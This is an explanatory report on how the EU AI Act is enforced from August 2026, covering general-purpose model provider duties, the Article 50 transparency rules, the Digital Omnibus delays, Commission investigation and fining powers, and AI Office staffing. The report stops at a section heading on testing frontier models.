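# The EU AI Act from August 2026: Enforcement Against General-Purpose AI Providers and the Article 50 Transparency Rules

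## What changed on 2 August 2026 and what did not

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Article 50 began to apply the same day. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to label deepfakes and some AI-written text, and to put machine-readable marks on AI output.

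The duties on model providers had already been legally binding since 2 August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) points out that the Commission had no formal power under the Act to investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later. The delay comes from Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. It applied Chapter V, which contains the duties, from August 2025, but delayed Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers. It gave no early start date to the section of Chapter IX on investigating those providers, so that section applied from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

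The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a provider meets its duties. In an FAQ on its new powers, the Commission called these dialogues its first tool of choice and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said the dialogues would continue, perhaps more intensively, and that the formal powers were for cases where dialogue is not enough.

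The Act's bans on practices such as using AI to manipulate people or score them unfairly have applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement of those bans also began in August 2026. The rules on high-risk AI systems, a large part of the Act, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but did not.

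### Models, systems and who answers for them

The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. Suppose a lab trains a large language model. This is a general-purpose AI model because it can competently perform many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. People cannot use the model on its own, so the lab adds an interface, instructions and filters and offers the result to the public as a chatbot, which is an AI system. If a bank then pays for access to the same model and builds a chatbot for its website to answer customers' questions about their accounts, that chatbot is a second AI system built on the same model.

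The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, including Article 3, which defines the two main roles. A provider develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes. The lab is therefore the provider of both its model and its chatbot. The bank is the provider of its own chatbot and also a deployer, because it uses that chatbot to serve customers. It is also a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds a system on someone else's model, in this case the lab's. A law firm whose staff draft letters with the lab's chatbot is only a deployer. Someone at home who asks the chatbot for a recipe is neither a provider nor a deployer.

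The lab could not avoid the rules on models by keeping the model to itself and releasing only the chatbot. A provider that builds its model into its own system and makes the system available has also placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An exception applies only if the provider uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model is not one with systemic risk (the most capable class, explained below).

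The bank might also modify the model, for instance by training it further on past customer enquiries. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifying or fine-tuning a model makes a company a model provider only in exceptional cases. Usually, the lab is responsible for the model and the bank for the chatbot.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they present systemic risk.

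### What model providers have owed since August 2025

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model meets the lower threshold for general-purpose AI if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a repost of the Commission's August 2025 notice. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into the model.

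Providers of models above that line have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in their current wording:

- Write technical documentation of the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what its evaluations found, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- Give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The bank in the example depends on this, since it has no way of examining how the lab trained the model.
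- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider has to identify and respect the opt-outs with which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary of training content has to be public. Providers of open-source models (those with a free licence and published parameters and architecture) do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

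Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Commission's examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower boundary. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on its capabilities or impact. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class unless the Commission accepts the argument.

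The first extra duty, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The two-week period can therefore start before training has finished. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

Article 55 adds the safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Terms like "adequate" and "state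 of the art" leave a lot open, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, discussed at the end of this section.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in its alert on the start of enforcement. The deadline depends on when the model was released, regardless of the company's age or size. A lab that released one model in spring 2025 and its successor that autumn has had to meet all the duties for the newer model since its release, and has faced possible enforcement over it since August 2026. It has until August 2027 to comply for the older model. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to determine which of their models the rules already cover and record the reasons. Labs replace their leading models often, so the transition probably matters most for older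 models that customers have built into products and do not want to replace.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

The high-risk rules did not start in August 2026 because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before they were due. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity law. Legislators separated the AI part from the rest and fast-tracked it because the deadline was approaching (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It made the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force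 today*, 2026).

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone systems in sensitive fields; Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The rules for this group were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to the old wording preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and now apply from 2 August 2028.

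According to the recitals of the Omnibus (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), the delay was due to the late arrival of the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, the national authorities, and the bodies that would assess conformity. The legislators believed that the benefits of keeping the original date did not justify the added costs.

Even under the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the date can go on selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

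Readers will often come across the old dates. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk framework, which was correct in August 2025 but is now wrong. The amended Article 113 adds to the confusion because it still opens with 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and covers the high-risk rules in a list of exceptions below.

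The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against model providers. It also left Article 50 in place, but gave providers of systems already on the market four extra months to mark their output in machine-readable form. The table gives the main dates as amended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain AI practices begin to apply |
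| July 2025 | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes out |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on providers of new general-purpose models begin, without enforcement by the Commission |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 10 June 2026 | The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content comes out |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopts its guidelines on Article 50 |
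| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| **2 August 2026** | **The Commission can enforce the duties on model providers; Article 50 begins to apply** |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty reaches systems that were on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material begin |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties on model providers reach models from before 2 August 2025 |
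| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin for stand-alone systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

### Who supervises what

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and under Article 3 of the Act, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

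The Omnibus changed how enforcement over AI systems is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Commission's proposal, while it was still under negotiation, as a further centralisation of enforcement. The final law extends the AI Office's powers but reserves several areas for national authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new arrangement from 2 August 2026.

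Under the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office has sole charge of two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model, where both come from the same provider or from providers in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group. Examples are a lab's own chatbot and a tutoring app that its sister company builds on the lab's model. The second is any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine as defined in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regardless of who made the model.

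Four exceptions take systems away from the AI Office even though model and system share a provider:

- systems related to products under the EU product legislation in Annex I;
- systems in critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III);
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice (part of point 8 of Annex III).

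The critical infrastructure exception is in the law, although *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, leaves it out. The exceptions apply only to the rule about shared providers, and the rule about very large platforms has none.

The third exception's cross-reference to Article 74(6) is odd because that paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, concerns only financial institutions. It puts their high-risk systems under the national financial supervisor when the systems are directly connected with a financial service, as a bank's system for scoring loan applicants would be. It is hard to tell from the text what the reference does for police and border authorities.

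National market surveillance authorities supervise everything else, and each member state must appoint at least one, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They supervise the bank's customer chatbot because the bank built the system and the lab built the model. They also supervise most deployers, since the AI Office covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. If a political party makes a deepfake with the lab's own image generator, the lab answers to the AI Office for the machine-readable mark, and the party answers to the authority in its own country for the visible label.

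The law gives national authorities and the AI Office some ways to cooperate. A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request to use its powers. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will do so and, if not, why. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

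The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is also their market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The Court of Justice is exempt from this supervision when it acts as a court.

### The codes and the guidelines

Three non-binding documents from 2025 and 2026 add detail that the articles leave out. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) of July 2025 sets out how model providers can meet Articles 53 and 55, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Transparency Code) of 10 June 2026 sets out how to meet two parts of Article 50, the marking of AI output and the labelling of deepfakes and certain texts. The Commission's first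 list of signatories to this code included more than 180 organisations.

Signing either code is voluntary and has limited legal effect. A provider may rely on the GPAI Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. Following such a standard would bring a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would start by assuming the company complies. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that neither code creates this presumption, so a signatory can still be in breach. A company that does not sign can still comply fully, but it must show the Commission or the competent authority that it has used another adequate means of compliance.

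The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve either code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the GPAI Code "general validity" across the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Commission has endorsed the Transparency Code on that basis. Article 53 still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. Recital 41 suggests reading "approved" as "assessed as adequate".

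The Transparency Guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, explain how the Commission interprets the whole of Article 50. According to the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, they define terms such as "deepfake" and give examples of what is in and out of scope. They matter most where the Transparency Code does not apply. There is no code for telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or that an emotion recognition system is observing them, so companies choose their own measures using the guidelines.

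## How the Commission can investigate, restrict and fine a model provider

Suppose the lab from the earlier example has a model with systemic risk, and the bank finds that customers can trick the chatbot it built on that model into revealing other people's account details. The lab knew of the weakness from its own tests but left it out of the documentation it gave the bank. The Commission could then use all of its powers over model providers, up to a fine, which the lab could contest in court.

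The Commission's powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It adopted the final text on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the powers began. The gap probably mattered little, because the Act calls for implementing rules only on evaluations and fines, and the Commission could already request information.

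*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures as a sequence designed to escalate. But the Commission can skip most of the steps. Before fining a provider, it only has to share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to reply.

| Step | Optional? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, alert or whistleblower report | Yes | Depends on the channel; the Commission can also act on its own initiative |
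| Structured dialogue | Yes | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Yes | Documentation under Articles 53 and 55, or other information necessary to assess compliance |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Yes | Insufficient information from a request, or an investigation of systemic risk at EU level |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | Yes | "Necessary and appropriate"; risk mitigation also needs serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
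| Interim measures | Yes | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |
| Preliminary findings and chance to reply | No, if a fine is to follow | None stated |
| Fine (Article 101) | Yes | An intentional or negligent breach |
| Court review | Yes | The provider has to bring an action |

### How a case starts

The bank can complain under Article 89, which gives this right to downstream providers, and the Commission has set up a channel for these complaints (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The bank fills in a form explaining why it counts as a downstream provider, what the facts are and which of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 it thinks the lab has breached. It then signs the form and emails it to the AI Office with any supporting evidence. The Commission's page is slightly misleading because it lists incident reporting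 and cybersecurity among the duties of all model providers, although Article 55 imposes them only for models with systemic risk.

The bank has to give its name. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that under the channel's privacy statement the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file. The company accused in the complaint can also get access to the file when it defends itself. A small firm whose whole product runs on one lab's model may well hesitate to accuse its supplier on those terms.

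Only those who build AI products on a model have a formal right to complain about it. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it covers only AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes that a lab ignored an opt-out from text and data mining therefore cannot file a formal complaint, unless the novelist also builds AI products on the lab's model. The AI Office could still act on a letter from the novelist, since it may monitor providers on its own initiative.

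An employee of the lab may know something the bank doesn't, for example that the lab cut short its tests for offensive cyber capabilities to meet a release date. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider, and its secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the tool opened at the end of November 2025, and its users can include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports about the AI Act, but the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that the legal protection against retaliation only began on 2 August 2026, so anonymity was the main protection the tool could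 offer for its first eight months.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may use its powers to look into the matter but is not obliged to.

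Article 88, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, allows national authorities to ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider where this is necessary and proportionate to help them with their own tasks.

### Dialogue and the request for information

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the lab informally, because it has said it prefers technical compliance dialogues. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" before any request for information, access to a model or measures. Unlike an informal conversation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

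The Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask for the documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. In the bank's case, the Commission might ask for everything the lab gave its downstream customers, the internal test results that mention the weakness, and the plans and logs for the cyber tests.

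The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The deadline has no minimum length. The lab can request more time before the deadline passes if it gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. The lab's lawyers may send the answer, but the lab remains responsible for its contents.

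If the lab intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or supplies incorrect information, the Commission can fine it up to the same maximum as for a breach of the safety duties. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for failures to provide information or access. Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures are in Article 99, which applies to information that companies supply to national authorities and to the bodies that assess conformity.

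For this reason, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to decide in advance who will handle a request and who will check the answers. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign the GPAI Code, and that those that don't should expect more requests, and more detailed ones.

### Testing the model

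The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. The Office can test whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk and does not require an earlier request for information. The Office must consult the AI Board in both cases, but the Board has no veto.

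The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The Act itself mentions application programming interfaces (APIs, the channel through which customers' software sends prompts to a model and receives answers) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's implementing regulation goes into much more detail. Access may extend to:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with which anyone who has suitable hardware can run it;
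- the source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system's state while the testers interact with it, which they may inspect and modify;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Even this list is open-ended. Employee access could matter a good deal, since a lab's staff may be able to run a model without the filters customers encounter. A tester who sees only the filtered version may learn how well the filters work but little about what the model could do without them.

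The decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also require a minimum speed and capacity, so that the lab cannot provide a connection too slow for serious testing. The lab must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may also require the lab to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The regulation does not describe the risk, but a lab that could read the testers' prompts would know what they were looking for and could adjust the model before the next round.

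The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which matters because it has few evaluation staff of its own. It can find them through an open call, choose them from a standing list it keeps, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. When judging an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with the provider being evaluated or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

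### Can the lab's secrets stay secret?

The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) singled out the March draft's broad potential access powers and tightly structured defence rights. A lab would probably worry most about its weights. A competitor or hostile state that obtained them could run the model without paying to train it, and could try to remove its safeguards. Source code and internal test results could also help a rival, and an outside expert given access to them might later work for one.

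Article 78 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, put adequate cybersecurity in place and delete the data once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It also requires experts to declare their interests, commit to confidentiality and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

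Most of these limits depend on the Commission's own judgement. It decides how much access is appropriate and which experts are independent enough. The lab may object to an expert, giving reasons, but the regulation provides for dismissing the expert on that basis only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission does not need a judge's approval before requesting access.

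The regulation also lets the Commission choose in each decision whether to inspect the weights on the lab's own machines or take a copy. Taking a copy is a much greater security risk. The logging rule also makes intruders harder to notice, since logs are one of the usual ways a company detects them. A lab could reasonably cite the words "to the extent necessary" to argue that it should keep its security logs and hide only the content of the tests.

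### Measures, commitments and emergency orders

Suppose the evaluation confirms that the model can help attackers break into computer systems to a degree that the lab's shortened tests missed. The European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that the lab:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by giving the bank and its other customers the missing information;
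- mitigate the risk, for instance with stronger filters, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can request a stronger filter, but the article sets no such condition for taking the model off the market. Wilson Sonsini describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as steps for serious cases. The Commission would surely have to use them that way, because any measure it requests must be necessary and appropriate, and a withdrawal is hard to justify if a filter would do.

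It is also unclear what recalling a model involves, because Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Recalling a system can mean disabling it after deployers already have it. A lab that offers its model through an API could do the equivalent by cutting off its European customers, including the bank, but a lab that has published its weights can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

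The lab may prefer to settle by offering, during the structured dialogue, to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law. Only providers of models with systemic risk have this option, and only for commitments that mitigate such a risk. The lab could settle the matter of its cyber tests this way, but Article 93 does not let it do the same for the documentation it withheld from the bank.

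Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. These add to any more specific rights in the AI Act, according to the recital reproduced in Springlex (2024).

The European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to take interim measures before it has opened proceedings, including ordering that a model be kept off the market. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

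The Commission's power to order interim measures may be open to legal challenge. Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures, and the implementing regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, which authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural rules for fines. A lab facing such an order could reasonably argue that the Commission gave itself a new power through an implementing act. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a lab for ignoring the order, because Article 101 refers only to measures under Article 93. The Commission could still fine the lab for the underlying infringement.

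### Preliminary findings and the right to reply

The Commission can do all of this without opening formal proceedings, which it opens when it is considering a fine. The regulation sets no threshold for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing them. The Digital Services Act is the nearest precedent for how quickly cases might move. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

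If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision under Article 101, it must close the proceedings by decision. If the bank's complaint led to the proceedings, the bank may give its views before they are closed. The Commission can reopen the case later, for example if the lab breaks binding commitments, if the closing decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

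If the Commission wants to continue, it sends the lab its preliminary findings. The lab has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can extend the deadline and may ignore anything that arrives after it. The reply may run to 50 pages, in a font of at least 12 points and with no more than 4,700 characters on a page, which allows roughly 35,000 to 40,000 English words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only provide evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The deadline is probably a tighter constraint than the page limit, especially if the lab needs to repeat the Commission's tests to dispute them.

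The lab can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. On request, it gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the lab names in advance, can normally see the full file unredacted, but they may not share it with the lab. Neither they nor the lab can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with other authorities.

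This arrangement protects the bank, which might have attached confidential details of its own security to the complaint. But the lab's engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to read some of the evidence about it. The outside experts have one week from receiving access to ask the Commission for a version they can show the lab, and the Commission will agree only if this is indispensable for the lab's defence.

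Anyone who has given the Commission documents, including the lab, may have to mark the business secrets in them and justify each claim. If they don't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. When the Commission wants to disclose something against the owner's wishes, it must give the owner a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the material, but must then wait at least another week before doing so.

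### How large the fine can be

To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the lab acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page covers four kinds of conduct: infringing the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a requested measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The same ceiling applies to all four. It is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher:

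fine ceiling = max(€15 million, 0.03 × annual worldwide turnover)

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, 3% of which is €15 million. Below that turnover, the €15 million limit applies, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Fine ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
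| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

These are maximums, and the actual fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the lab made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, and notes that the percentage is lower than under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%).

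Article 99 sets separate fines for AI systems, including for breaches of the transparency rules in Article 50. The basic ceiling for these breaches is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the lower amount applies. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up, except for fines over prohibited AI practices, where the basic ceiling is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

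The difference is large for a start-up that trains its own model. If it has a turnover of €20 million and counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, it can be fined at most €600,000 when its chatbot fails to tell people that they are dealing with AI. If it fails to document the model inside the chatbot, the maximum is €15 million, 25 times as much, because Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small firms. The start-up's only protection against a fine that large is the requirement that fines be proportionate.

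The Commission also has stronger powers against the lab's own chatbot than against the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* page says the AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments on providers of systems it supervises, for each day they fail to comply with an order. PPC Land reads the limit as 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion.

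Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers, although Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set the amount, and the regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. Articles 88 to 94 also don't allow the Commission to inspect a model provider's offices, although the AI Office can inspect offices when it investigates an AI system. A provider that refuses to hand over its model therefore risks a large fine, but apparently not a further penalty for each day it refuses.

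### Time limits and the Court of Justice

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the period begins when it stops. Requests for information, requests for model access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings restart the five-year period, but the Commission must impose the fine within ten years. Whether it can fine a lab for conduct from before August 2026 became a practical question in the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

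For example, the lab might send the bank the missing information in March 2027, ending that breach. The Commission then has until March 2032. If it sends a request for information in June 2030, a new five-year period runs to June 2035. An invitation to a structured dialogue in May 2034 would extend this to May 2039, but the ten-year limit expires first, in March 2037. Once a decision to fine the lab is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and attempts to enforce payment restart that period.

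The lab can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The time limit for imposing a fine pauses while the case is pending, so if the Court annuls the decision because of a procedural mistake, the Commission may still have time to correct the mistake and fine the lab again.

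## The AI Office's capacity to evaluate models

If the Commission decided to test a lab's model, the work would probably fall to the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people. The unit can call on outside experts and contractors, but it also has other work.

Published staff figures differ, mostly because they count different things. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, answered a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller about whether the EU had enough technical staff. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the "evaluation unit" at 36. Two days later Soares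 published a breakdown from a Commission official, along with a lower estimate of enforcement staff from Chloé Touzet of the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI.

| Figure | Date (2026) | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | June | The whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Over 40 | June | The AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | 28 July | The "evaluation unit" | Stan |
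| 145 | 30 July | The whole AI Office, in six teams | Soares |
| 38 | 30 July | The AI safety unit | Soares |
| 34 | 30 July | The regulation and compliance unit | Soares |
| About 35 | 30 July | People working on enforcement, as estimated by SaferAI | Soares |

Stan's figure of 36 is most likely the safety unit's headcount, since it is close to the official's 38. Staff turnover, or a different way of counting temporary staff, could explain the small gaps between 36, 38 and "over 40". The headline about a 36-person team is misleading, though, because the lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit also enforce the Act. The two units together have 72 people, about half of the Office.

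More staff may come in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September for about 40 contract posts, mainly in these two units. If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the units would grow by more than half. Soares reports a proposal for 38 additional staff, which may well be mostly the same posts. Both the recruitment and the proposal depend on the 2027 budget.

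The hiring conditions could put off some of the people the Office most needs. Applicants must be EU citizens, so a British or American specialist who has spent years testing models for a lab can't apply without an EU passport. They must also know two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six.

### What testing a frontier model takes

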